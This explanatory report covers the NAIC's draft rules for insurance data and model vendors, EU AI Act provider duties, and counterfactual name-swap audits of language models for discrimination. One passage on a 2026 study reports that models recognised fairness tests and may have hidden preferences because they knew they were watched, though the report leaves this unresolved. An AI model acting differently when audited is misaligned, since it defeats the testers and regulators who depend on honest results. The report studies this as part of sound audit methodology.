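A working group chaired by Jason Lapham of Colorado published the NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025) for comment in December 2025. A much narrower draft, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), followed in July. On 16 November, Lapham opened a further version, dated 4 November, for comment until 30 December, according to the NAIC's *Exposure Document Index*. The terms below come from the December and July drafts and may have changed in the November version.

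| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of insurance | All | Property and casualty |
| Uses | Those with direct consumer impact, such as pricing, underwriting, claims, marketing and fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Registration | Compulsory before insurers may use the product | Voluntary |
| Place of registration | Each state, or a national database | A shared registry at the NAIC |
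| Filing of models | When a state asks, for instance because a method is new or opaque | In the insurer's own filing or a separate one, under each state's existing rules |
| If a vendor withholds information | The state may disallow the model | The state may prohibit insurers from using the model or data |

When a vendor registers under the July draft, it names its owners, its responsible officers and the insurers that have bought its products. It describes each model's purpose, assumptions, inputs, limitations, performance and validation. If it sells data, it describes the data's accuracy, completeness, representativeness and origin. It also commits to answering regulators within set times. Regulators may ask for model documentation, specifications of inputs and outputs, change logs and "any fairness/bias testing results".

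Neither draft requires a vendor to test for bias, and because of the word "any", a vendor that has never tested has nothing to hand over. The insurer still has a duty to test. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the registry is not meant to relieve insurers of checking their vendors.

Each year, a senior leader at the vendor must attest that its governance programme is effective and that its products comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them. The vendor in the roof example could not know whether its product complied, because the gap came from one insurer's mix of reports.

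Registration is voluntary, but a vendor can't always avoid regulators by not registering. If an insurer uses a vendor's model, the vendor must give the regulator the same kind of information an insurer would have to give about its own model. If the vendor doesn't, the regulator may bar insurers from using the model in that state. However, the NAIC draft does not change which models each state requires insurers to file. In a state that doesn't require them to file underwriting models, the regulator might not learn of an unregistered vendor's model until it examined an insurer that used it.

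Vendors that register must also report material changes to their models. In January 2026, Sam Kloese, who reviews pricing models at the NAIC, asked whether this includes a "refresh", in which a company updates a model with new data but keeps exactly the same variables. He wrote that insurers generally file refreshes, but some vendors are unsure whether they have to. The July draft still doesn't define a material change, so a vendor could decide that moving to a new base model isn't one, as an insurer could under Colorado's rule. Kloese's description of a refresh is also hard to apply to a language model, because its input is text before and after any update.

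### What insurers, vendors and consumer advocates want

Most of the insurers and vendors who commented on the December draft wanted it to be narrower or voluntary. Gyger and Bayerle (2026), writing for the life insurers' association ACLI, argued in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* that compulsory registration of vendors is unnecessary because insurers are already responsible for complying with the law. They also said they knew of no insurance code that would authorise it. They proposed a voluntary scheme that would recognise a vendor's AI policies instead of judging its individual models, and they wanted data vendors left out.

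The NAIC published their letter along with others, several of which complained of duplicated work. APCIA, which represents property and casualty insurers, pointed out that its members already file pricing models, disclose data sources and undergo examinations. In return for the new oversight, the Committee of Annuity Insurers wanted insurers to be able to rely on regulators' approval of a vendor and spend less on their own checks. Relying on that approval would be risky for discrimination testing. The home insurer in the example would have relied on a vendor whose test showed no gap.

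Insurance Services Office (ISO), which sells data and analysis to property and casualty insurers, objected mainly to the number of registrations. It estimated that there would be over 43,000, assuming that each of the 800 or more start-ups at a 2025 industry conference would register in 54 jurisdictions. The July draft's shared registry largely resolves this objection. The American InsurTech Council, whose supporters include more than 120 start-ups and technology developers, feared that fixed compliance costs would drive small vendors out. One of its proposed exemptions was for vendors that serve several industries and do less than 25% of their business in insurance. This would help some small companies, but it would also exempt the largest developers of general-purpose models, no matter how many insurers used their products.

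On trade secrets, APCIA warned that disclosing a model's logic and the origin of its data could expose a vendor to subpoenas and reverse engineering. The health insurers' association AHIP added that most states treat filings as public records. Under the July draft, the NAIC would share material that a vendor marks as confidential only with states that have the authority to keep it confidential. Some states may need new laws to get that authority, and until they pass them, their regulators might see less of the registry than regulators in other states.

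A regulator could avoid part of this conflict with a behavioural test, by submitting made-up inspection reports and comparing the model's recommendations without seeing its weights or training data. The July draft's summary mentions "direct access" to vendors' models, but its list of what regulators may request consists mostly of existing documents and test results and doesn't mention running new cases.

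In the same set of letters, 25 of the NAIC's consumer representatives proposed a broader registration requirement. Every data or model vendor doing business with an insurer would have to register, although regulators would still review only uses that directly affect consumers. The representatives argued that a vendor may not know how an insurer will use its product, and that the insurer may not know either when it signs the contract. This argument is particularly strong for language models, since an insurer can buy one to answer emails and later use it to summarise claims. The representatives also opposed an exemption for small vendors and asked that bias test results include effects on specific populations.

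By March the working group was leaning towards the industry's position on scope. Silverstein (2026), in *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting*, reported that the group described registration as a route to transparency rather than a full licensing process, and agreed to discuss narrowing the requirement. The July draft covers pricing and underwriting, the two functions ISO had suggested, and makes registration voluntary, as ACLI had proposed. It still covers data vendors, and it is the first phase of a planned wider framework, so claims handling may return later.

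### Whether the definitions cover language models

Health insurers disagreed about how rules should treat general-purpose models. AHIP asked for an exemption for the providers of models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because it expected these providers to refuse to register and health plans to lose access to widely used technology. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association wanted "model" to mean AI systems, including language models, whose original outputs influence insurance decisions. A rule could satisfy both requests by covering the insurance product and exempting the developer of the base model it uses.

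The July draft comes close to that result. It defines an underwriting model as a representation of the relationships between risk characteristics, exposures and expected insurance outcomes, designed to inform or automate decisions to accept, decline or modify a risk. Developers design base models for many tasks, so a base model probably doesn't qualify. A vendor that fine-tunes one to recommend accepting or declining applicants probably produces an underwriting model. The vendor could still object that a model trained on underwriters' past decisions represents those decisions rather than expected insurance outcomes.

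Extraction is a harder case. A model that only finds the roof's age in an inspection report gives no underwriting guidance. But the draft's definition of underwriting data includes "output from other models supplied by third-parties", so the supplier might count as a data vendor. If the insurer got the roof's age straight from a developer's hosted model, the same words might even cover the developer, though this seems an unlikely reading for a company that sells a general service. The table applies both drafts to the main possibilities:

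| Company's role | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Developer supplies a base model to a software vendor only | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Developer supplies a base model directly to an insurer for underwriting | Probably covered | Probably not, unless its output counts as underwriting data |
| Vendor fine-tunes a model to recommend decisions on home insurance applications | Covered | Probably covered |
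| Vendor fine-tunes a model to extract facts for those decisions | Covered | Perhaps, as a data vendor |
| Vendor fine-tunes a model to recommend decisions on claims | Covered | Not covered |
| Insurer fine-tunes a base model itself | Insurer not covered as a vendor | Insurer not covered as a vendor |

The December draft's first two results follow from its definition of a third party, which was an organisation that engages with an insurer to provide data, models or outputs for functions such as underwriting and claims. A developer that deals only with the software vendor does not engage with the insurer, so it falls outside this definition.

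The omission of claims matters more for language models than for scoring models because claims work relies heavily on text. The July draft lists the Unfair Claims Settlement Act among the laws it should help states enforce, but none of its definitions covers a claims model. The draft would not cover the disability insurer's claims assistant from the previous section, both because the assistant handles claims and because disability income insurance isn't property and casualty insurance.

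### When EU law treats a company as a provider

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them. Both sets place most duties on the "provider", but a company can be the provider of a system without being the provider of the model inside it.

The rules for a system depend mostly on its purpose. A company is the provider of a high-risk system if it develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. It also becomes the provider if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk. Life underwriting is a high-risk use, so a vendor that fine-tunes a model for it and sells the result under its own name is the provider, and the insurer that buys it is the deployer. But if an insurer turns a general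 chatbot into a life underwriting tool, the insurer becomes the provider, even if it only writes instructions and doesn't change the model's weights. The chatbot's original supplier must then cooperate and share necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

For models, the European Commission looks at the amount of training. Its guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and an insurer fine-tunes it by going three times through 20,000 files of 5,000 tokens each:

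20,000 × 5,000 × 3 = 300 million tokens

300 million ÷ 15 trillion = 0.002%

For the same model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the insurer is far below the 33% threshold. The threshold is a poor guide to discrimination, because experiments on fine-tuning show that far smaller amounts of training can change how a model behaves.

The developer therefore remains the provider of the model. It must give companies that build on the model some documentation, including the type and origin of the training data. The Act also requires fuller documentation that covers methods of detecting bias in the data, but the developer only has to give this to regulators who ask for it, not to insurers.

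The EU Act's high-risk uses include life and health insurance but not home or car insurance, while the reverse is true of the NAIC's July draft.

### What developers publish about bias

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that reports tests of its abilities and safety. The 2025 cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 included results on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes that Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. A question in this style might describe a Black customer and a white customer at an insurance office and ask which one lied on a claim. In one version, the text doesn't indicate who lied, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. In another, the text states who lied, and the tester checks whether the model gives that answer even when it contradicts the stereotype.

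For questions without a clue, Parrish and colleagues calculate bias like this:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × s − 1)

Here s is the share of answers naming a person that follow the stereotype. If a model gets 980 of 1,000 such questions right, and 15 of its 20 wrong answers follow the stereotype, its score is 0.02 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.01, or 1%. A score of 0 means no bias in either direction.

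A low BBQ score is reassuring about crude stereotyping, but the test differs from the home insurer's use of the model. BBQ questions involve choosing between two people, while the insurer's software reads one applicant's report at a time. The software may also have to recommend a decision where "can't tell" would be an acceptable answer on BBQ. In addition, the developer tested its own model, before the vendor fine-tuned it and added instructions. A model with a score of 0 could still misread handwritten reports three times as often as typed ones, and the insurer would find that out only by checking the extracted facts against the reports.

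The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association suggested that a standards body such as NIST, the US standards agency, develop a common format for what developers disclose to insurers. To help with discrimination testing, such a disclosure would need to identify the exact version of the model and report error rates by group on documents like those insurers use. Because it couldn't cover later changes, an insurer could also negotiate a contract term that requires the vendor to give notice before changing the base model or its fine-tuning, early enough for the insurer to repeat its tests.

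## Controlled experiments that change one detail of a case

An insurer can test whether its language model responds to race by submitting two copies of a claim file that differ only in the name. Any difference between the recommendations must then be due to the name or to chance. The insurer doesn't have to wait for months of real decisions or estimate any customer's race. Researchers have run such counterfactual tests on dozens of language models, with conflicting results. In 2026, one team found that models denied mortgages more often in neighbourhoods with more minority residents, while two other teams found no reliable disadvantage for minority applicants or patients.

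### From job applications to language models

Social scientists designed this kind of experiment to test for discrimination in people's decisions. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues note in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) that researchers and government agencies have used these "correspondence experiments" for at least fifty years to study discrimination in hiring, housing and other areas. In one published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under different names. Employers called back applicants with White-sounding names more often than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names.

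An employer would probably notice two identical résumés, so field researchers usually compare average callback rates across many employers. A tester can give both versions of the same file to a language model that keeps no memory between requests, then compare the results pair by pair.

### Flips, net shift and chance variation

Suppose the disability insurer from earlier sections takes 1,000 closed claim files and runs each through its claims assistant twice, once with a name common among White Americans and once with a name common among Black Americans. The results look like this:

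| | Black-named copy: pay | Black-named copy: don't pay |
|---|---|---|
| White-named copy: pay | 790 | 30 |
| White-named copy: don't pay | 10 | 170 |

The recommendation changes, or flips, in 40 of the 1,000 pairs, so the flip rate is 4%. In 30 of those pairs the Black-named copy does worse, and in 10 the White-named copy does. The net shift is the difference between the two:

net shift = (30 − 10) / 1,000 = 2 percentage points

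This equals the gap between the two payment rates, 82% and 80%. To check whether chance could explain it, an analyst can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 960 pairs that did not flip:

McNemar's statistic = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

If the name made no difference, flips would go each way about equally often, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 5% of the time and reach 10 about 0.2% of the time.

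The flip rate and the net shift measure different things. With 20 flips in each direction, the flip rate would still be 4%, but the net shift would be zero. With 200 flips against Black-named claimants and 180 against White-named ones, the net shift would still be 2 points. But McNemar's statistic would be only 400 / 380, or about 1.05, which chance could easily produce.

Pairing reduces the number of decisions needed. If the true flip rate is 4% and the true net shift is 2 points, about 780 pairs give an 80% chance of a significant result. An outcome test comparing payment rates of 82% and 80% among different people would need about 6,000 decisions per group for the same chance.

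Some models give a score instead of a yes or no. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, use the mean absolute score difference, the average size of the change regardless of direction. If one file's score falls from 70 to 66 and another's rises from 60 to 64, the mean absolute difference is 4, although the average score has not changed. A tester who wants to know whether one group does worse also needs the average signed difference, which counts increases as positive and decreases as negative.

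Language models can give different answers to the same case because most systems choose their words partly at random. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call the share of answers that change on a rerun the noise floor. They cite Bellibatlu and colleagues, who found noise floors from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models in clinical tasks. A tester who doesn't rerun the unchanged case may therefore mistake this random variation for bias.

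Suppose the insurer reruns its 1,000 files unchanged, and 20 recommendations flip, 10 in each direction. The noise floor is then 2%, so chance probably explains about half of the 4% flip rate. Chance does not explain the net shift, because random flips in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

### The audits of 2023 and 2024

Researchers at Anthropic applied the method to a wide range of imagined decisions. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions, on matters from work visas to mortgages. One concerned paying an insurance claim. They filled each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 versions, and worded all of them so that "yes" favoured the person. They then compared each group with a 60-year-old white man:

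discrimination score = ln(odds of "yes" for the group) − ln(odds of "yes" for the white man)

A score of 0 means equal treatment. If the model's probability of answering yes is 50% for the white man, a score of +1 means it is 73% for the other person.

In the experiments, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people of races other than white, and disfavoured people over 60. Race had a much smaller effect when a name implied it than when the question stated it. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to think about how to avoid discrimination, greatly reduced the differences in both directions.

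For insurance, the result on age needs the most careful interpretation. Insurers can legitimately use age to price a disability policy, but age usually has no bearing on whether an injury meets the policy's definition of disability. The main estimates pool all 70 scenarios, and even a separate result for a single invented claim would not represent claims work.

Gaebler and colleagues used real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, selecting 801 applicants who had supplied both a résumé and a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and other clues. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, rated the applicants from 1 to 5. The researchers also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity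 more than 90% of the time. Without this check, a tester cannot know whether a model treated two groups alike or failed to detect the clues.

The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The pattern held when the researchers reworded the instructions or gave the models only the résumé.

They also removed names and pronouns from the real applications. The gaps in ratings between groups barely changed, and a statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text. This is their most useful finding for insurers, because a system that deletes every name before processing a file would pass a name-swapping test but could still treat people differently based on other details that reveal their group.

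### Mortgage applications in different neighbourhoods

One way to test the effect of such indirect information is to change the neighbourhood. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) started with real mortgage applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They matched each application's area with a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region that had a similar relative income. A model then read each application twice, once with each area's figures. The area's percentage of minority residents changed, and its relative income changed slightly, but the applicant's income, loan, debts and loan-to-value ratio stayed the same. This produced 8,373 pairs from five states.

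Three of the four models denied the minority-area version significantly more often in most combinations of state and group. Averaged over the 15 combinations, the gap was 12.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8 for a related model fine-tuned for finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 for Mistral-7B. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications described as coming from Hispanic areas and 34.0% of the same applications described as coming from White areas.

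The models also had to choose from nine standard reasons for each denial. Agarwal and colleagues compared these reasons only where a model had denied both versions. A test of approvals alone would have found almost nothing wrong with Mistral-7B, but its reasons for denial differed between the versions. For Hispanic areas in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority version and 2.56 for the White version. It chose "Other" for 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the White ones.

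Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for the minority version in 13 of the 15 combinations, although both versions had the same loan-to-value ratio, which measures collateral directly. Reasons also matter to insurance claimants. If an insurer tells the warehouse supervisor that her doctor's report is incomplete, she can get a better one, but she can't do much if the stated reason is "other".

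Instructions also reduced bias less reliably in the mortgage audit than in Anthropic's study. An instruction to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut the average gap for Llama-3.1-8B from 12.0 points to 5.6, but slightly raised the gap for Qwen2.5-7B. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to act as a fair lending examiner increased its gap to 14.1. A general instruction to be fair and obey the law raised the gap for Qwen2.5-7B from 4.1 to 6.8. Under that instruction, models also used "Other" significantly more often for minority areas in 35 of 60 combinations of model, state and group, up from 20.

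Several features of the design may have made the gaps larger than an insurer would see. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that public mortgage data lack credit scores and savings, so the models may have relied more heavily on the neighbourhood. The researchers also used a chat format that differed from the one developers had used to train three of the models. The application stated the percentage of minority residents outright, and its presence on the form may have led the models to treat it as relevant. A home insurer's model would more likely receive only an address.

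### Call transcripts and patients in pain

The transcripts in the contact-centre study come closest to the long, untidy text in claims files. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues gave 18 models 3,000 real call transcripts and had the models grade the employees who had taken the calls, for example on whether an employee had acknowledged the customer's concern. The researchers varied 13 kinds of detail, including names, mentions of a disability, politeness and the employee's past performance. They used another language model to check that each edited transcript kept its meaning.

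Flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0% across models. Larger models with more training in following human preferences tended to flip less, but more accurate models were not necessarily fairer. Instructing the models to be fair helped only modestly. The flip rates count changes in both directions, so they do not show that any group did worse. They also fall within the range of noise floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues found, although those came from different tasks.

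Information about past performance had the strongest effect, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. The equivalent in a claims file is a remark by an earlier examiner, such as "claimant seems to exaggerate". Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage in which a single sentence with stigmatising language led models to recommend less aggressive treatment. If examiners wrote such remarks more often about one group, a test that changed only the name would miss the effect, because the remark would appear in both copies.

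Medical judgement is also close to what a disability insurer's model does, and the largest recent audit of it found no disadvantage for minority patients. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each combining a model with settings such as step-by-step reasoning. The models read descriptions of patients in pain, rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give opioids. Fifty of the cases came from an existing set written by a clinician. The descriptions either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them through a name.

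The researchers made 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient. At the usual 5% level, that many comparisons could produce dozens of apparent differences by chance, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each one. No difference was significant after this correction. Six were significant under a weaker correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients.

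On the clinician's cases, every difference in pain ratings was statistically equivalent to zero within about a quarter of a point, which is stronger evidence than a lack of statistical significance. The results for opioid decisions are less certain. A smaller first study of four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid. In the larger study, 9 of 238 comparisons could not rule out a 10-point difference.

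Changing the patient's identity altered answers a median of only 0.5 percentage points more often than rerunning the same prompt. Gemma 3, a Google model, seemed to rate the pain of White men slightly lower than that of every other group. Most of this difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker, which received the lowest average rating of all 16 names. If the researchers had used only that name for White men, they might have reported a racial effect.

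Other choices made far more difference. Depending on the configuration, 6% to 93% of responses gave the White male patient a high opioid dose. For Gemma 3, the high-dose share was about 25 percentage points higher when an outside provider ran the model than when the researchers ran a compressed copy on their own computer. The software and prompt format also differed, so the researchers could not isolate the cause. Insurers therefore can't assume that a test of a vendor's demonstration version applies to the version they use.

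### When the audit affects the result

The way a tester poses the question can also affect the result. Earlier in 2026, Martin Lukk reported that models allocating charitable aid favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 from China, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra from the United States. In each field, they combined 12 profiles with 40 names and had the models rate the profiles, make yes-or-no decisions and rank the profiles four at a time.

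They did not find the reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons, which covered three fields, four groups and three formats, was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black-named applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White-named ones, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often. On the five-point rating scale, Black-named applicants scored 0.047 points higher, about half the advantage Lukk had reported.

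A result like this is informative only if the test could have detected a real difference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them:

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

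The analysis reliably detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The largest penalty in Lukk's rankings was 0.067 of a rank position, also too small to detect reliably. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test, which can show that any difference is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand. After they collected more hiring data, the test ruled out a penalty of that size for Black-named job applicants. In lending and triage, the rankings were too imprecise to detect or rule out such a penalty.

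The researchers also tested whether models recognise an audit. In the most transparent version, a model ranked four identical applications under names associated with four races. When they later showed the model its request and a list of possible purposes, it chose a test of fairness every time. Without a list, models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

The models ranked all four applicants equally in every transparent test, and they may have been hiding a preference because they knew they were being watched. But they also ranked the applicants equally when the four applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they described those requests as fairness tests just as often. The otherwise identical text may therefore have caused both the ties and the recognition. Under either explanation, a test in which every applicant ties cannot show how a model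 ranks applicants who differ.

Disguising the tests made them much harder to recognise. When the applications varied in quality as well as name, models mentioned fairness only 2% of the time without a list of options. With the list, they chose fairness 70% of the time, but they chose it 74% of the time for similar rankings that had no racial contrast, so the list seems to have suggested the answer. For single applications, models mentioned fairness 0% of the time without a list. This is encouraging for insurers, whose models usually read one file at a time.

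The order of candidates affected the rankings about as much as any demographic trait did. Candidates listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference is within the margin of error, so the study does not establish that order matters more. Candidate order is irrelevant when a model reads one claim. However, the order of documents within a file might influence the model, so a tester should keep that order the same in both copies.

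Vohra and Ravikiran also caught one of their own errors. With one alternative wording, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the schedule had paired those names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, these applications had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones paired with White names. When the researchers compared the names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

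It is unclear why Young and Matthews found no reliable disparity in lending when Agarwal and colleagues found large ones. The mortgage audit used smaller and older models, but Young and Matthews also tested several small models and found no disadvantage for minority patients. The studies' different cues may be a better explanation. Young and Matthews cite work by Tonneau and colleagues, who found across 14.8 million prompts that using different cues for the same group can change conclusions about bias, even about its direction. Running name and neighbourhood versions of the same mortgage applications through both sets of models could separate these explanations.

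None of the audits from 2024 and 2026 tested an insurance decision, and Anthropic's audit included only the one question about a claim. An insurer can use their methods and avoid their mistakes, but it can't rely on their results.

### An audit an insurer could run

Suppose the disability insurer wants to test its claims assistant, which recommends payment, further investigation or denial. It draws 2,000 closed claims at random from those it did not use for fine-tuning. It needs many files, because 2,000 pairs made from 50 files would tell the insurer little about the rest of its claims. It also removes anything the assistant would not normally see, especially the final decision, which it might copy. In a pilot, Young and Matthews left the patient's pain rating in the text, and their models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of responses. If almost every claim has an obvious answer, few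 recommendations can change, so the insurer should add a separate sample of claims that examiners found difficult.

It then makes two edited copies of each file. Comparing an edited copy with the original would be simpler, but any traces of editing would then appear in only one version. The insurer runs three sets of pairs:

- Names, with at least ten per group, so that one unusual name can't determine the result.
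- Addresses, in areas with similar incomes but a different racial make-up.
- Phrasing in the claimant's own statement that suggests English is her second language, with the facts unchanged.

The audit should not state anyone's race, because real claim files rarely do and because stated labels tended to produce larger effects than names in both Anthropic's study and the pain audit. A reviewer checks that the medical facts match in both copies and that nothing contradicts the new identity. Tests for sex discrimination need particular care, since changing the name and pronouns could produce a man with a record of pregnancy. On a sample of files, the insurer also asks the model to guess the claimant's background, as Gaebler and colleagues did, to confirm that it detects the cue.

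The insurer must test the whole deployment, with the same settings as in live use. It submits one file at a time in the usual format, in a separate environment where the system can't pay anyone or send letters. It runs every copy three times to measure how much the results vary by chance, and counts a copy as "pay" if the assistant recommends payment at least twice. It also compares requests for more documents, referrals for investigation and the reasons given for denial. If the model only extracts facts, the insurer instead counts how often a diagnosis or date changes when the name changes.

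This tests the assistant but not the examiner who makes the decision. To test examiners too, the insurer could slip some edited files into their ordinary work and give each examiner only one version of any file. The method originated in similar field studies of people.

Before looking at the results, the analyst tests the calculation by changing the recommendation for the Black-named copy from payment to investigation in 40 of the 2,000 files. She then checks that the measured net shift grows by 2 percentage points. This doesn't test whether the edited cues can reveal a biased model. To test that, the insurer can instruct a test copy of the assistant to doubt claimants from certain areas, then run the whole audit on it. If the model doesn't follow the instruction, the insurer can train the test copy on deliberately skewed examples instead. If the audit misses a planted bias large enough to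 matter, a pass is very weak evidence that the real system is unbiased.

The insurer also writes down its main comparison and its threshold in advance, so nobody can choose them to suit the results. Colorado's draft threshold of 5 points would be too high here, because it was meant for gaps between real groups, which may differ in risk. In this test only the claimant's name changes, and it has no bearing on whether her injury meets the policy's definition. But a threshold of zero would be unworkable, because no finite test can prove that two rates are exactly equal.

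Suppose the insurer chooses 2 points, or 20 claimants in every 1,000. It calculates a 90% interval, the usual choice for an equivalence test at the 5% level:

net shift ± 1.645 × √[(flip rate − net shift²) / number of pairs]

The rates in this formula are proportions, so 4% is 0.04. The system passes if the whole interval lies within 2 points of zero, and fails if the whole interval lies beyond 2 points. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. With 2,000 pairs, four possible results would look like this:

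| Flips against Black-named copies | Flips against White-named copies | Net shift | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 1.0 points | 0.3 to 1.7 | Pass |
| 60 | 20 | 2.0 points | 1.3 to 2.7 | Inconclusive |
| 210 | 190 | 1.0 points | −0.6 to 2.6 | Inconclusive |
| 90 | 10 | 4.0 points | 3.2 to 4.8 | Fail |

With 50 flips against 30, the system passes even though the difference is statistically significant (McNemar's statistic is 5). The name probably has a small effect, and the insurer should report it and look for the cause. With 210 flips against 190, the net shift is the same, but the model is so unstable that the insurer can't rule out a shift above 2 points. The insurer could add files, or run each copy more times to reduce the random flips.

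A pass applies only to the version tested. If the vendor replaces the base model, the insurer can rerun the saved pairs the same day, and this need not be expensive. Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for all their responses from commercial providers, although long claim files would cost more. A pass also does not rule out gaps that come from the diagnoses, doctors' opinions or examiners' remarks. Only an outcome test on real claimants could reveal those gaps.

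## Experiments on what fine-tuning changes

Suppose the developer of the disability insurer's base model runs a counterfactual test and finds that a claimant's name makes no difference. The insurer then fine-tunes the model on 20,000 closed claim files. Whether this result still holds depends on how much of the adapted model's behaviour comes from the files rather than the base model. Researchers have compared models before and after further training, mostly on hiring, lending and general language tasks. None of the studies below compares protected groups in insurance decisions before and after fine-tuning.

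### How a model learns past decisions

Fine-tuning makes the recorded decision a more probable output for each file, whether or not the decision was right. Suppose some of the closed files are claims for back pain that no scan confirms. Half come from group A and half from group B, and both groups' claims are equally well founded, but examiners paid 60% of A's and 40% of B's. The files don't state anyone's group. They do name the clinic, and 90% of the claimants from clinic 1 belong to A, while 90% of those from clinic 2 belong to B. The payment rates in the training data are therefore:

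clinic 1: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%

clinic 2: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 40% = 42%

If nothing else in the letters helps predict the decision, a well-trained model will give "pay" a probability of 58% for clinic 1 and 42% for clinic 2. The effect on claimants then depends on how the system chooses its answer. If it chooses at random using these probabilities, it recommends payment for about 56% of A's claims and 44% of B's. If it always gives the more probable answer, it recommends payment for everyone from clinic 1 and nobody from clinic 2. That means 90% of A's claims and 10% of B's, an 80-point gap where the examiners' was 20 points. Real letters contain more information, so a real model would rarely be this extreme. A test that changed only names would miss the gap with either method, because the model relies on the clinic.

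Agreement with past decisions, the usual measure of success, would also fail to detect bias. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on millions of warranty claims to recommend a corrective action from a written description of the problem. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In about 80% of the cases they evaluated, the recommendation was nearly identical to the recorded action, a much better result than commercial general-purpose models achieved. Fine-tuning can evidently reproduce past practice closely, including any bias in it.

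Gaps in old records can also make bias impossible to check. Feng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few*, fine-tuned a language model on credit, fraud and insurance data, including claims from a travel insurer in Singapore. Gender was missing from 71% of the travel records, so they dropped the gender field. This is sensible when preparing data for prediction, but it means nobody can compare the model's results for men and women on those claims.

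### Whether the base model's bias carries over

The bias transfer hypothesis is the idea that a base model passes its biases on to models built from it. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested it on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far smaller than current ones. They fine-tuned the model for two tasks: guessing people's occupations from online biographies without pronouns, and detecting toxic comments. Before fine-tuning, they altered the base model by applying a debiasing method, adding random noise to its weights, or removing all its original training.

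These changes mostly didn't alter the fine-tuned model's bias, though they should have if the bias had come from the base model. The fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon's biography when the surgeon was a man rather than a woman, however strongly the researchers applied the debiasing method.

The fine-tuning data explained much more than the base model's bias did. In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that were about women was associated with a 6.5% increase in women's rate of correct classification relative to men's. A large reduction in the base model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Yet when Steed and colleagues resampled the data to equalize the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the fine-tuned model's bias barely changed. They point out that resampling doesn't change the wording used to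 describe each person. The back pain example has a related problem, since its files already contain equal numbers from both groups and the bias is in the decisions.

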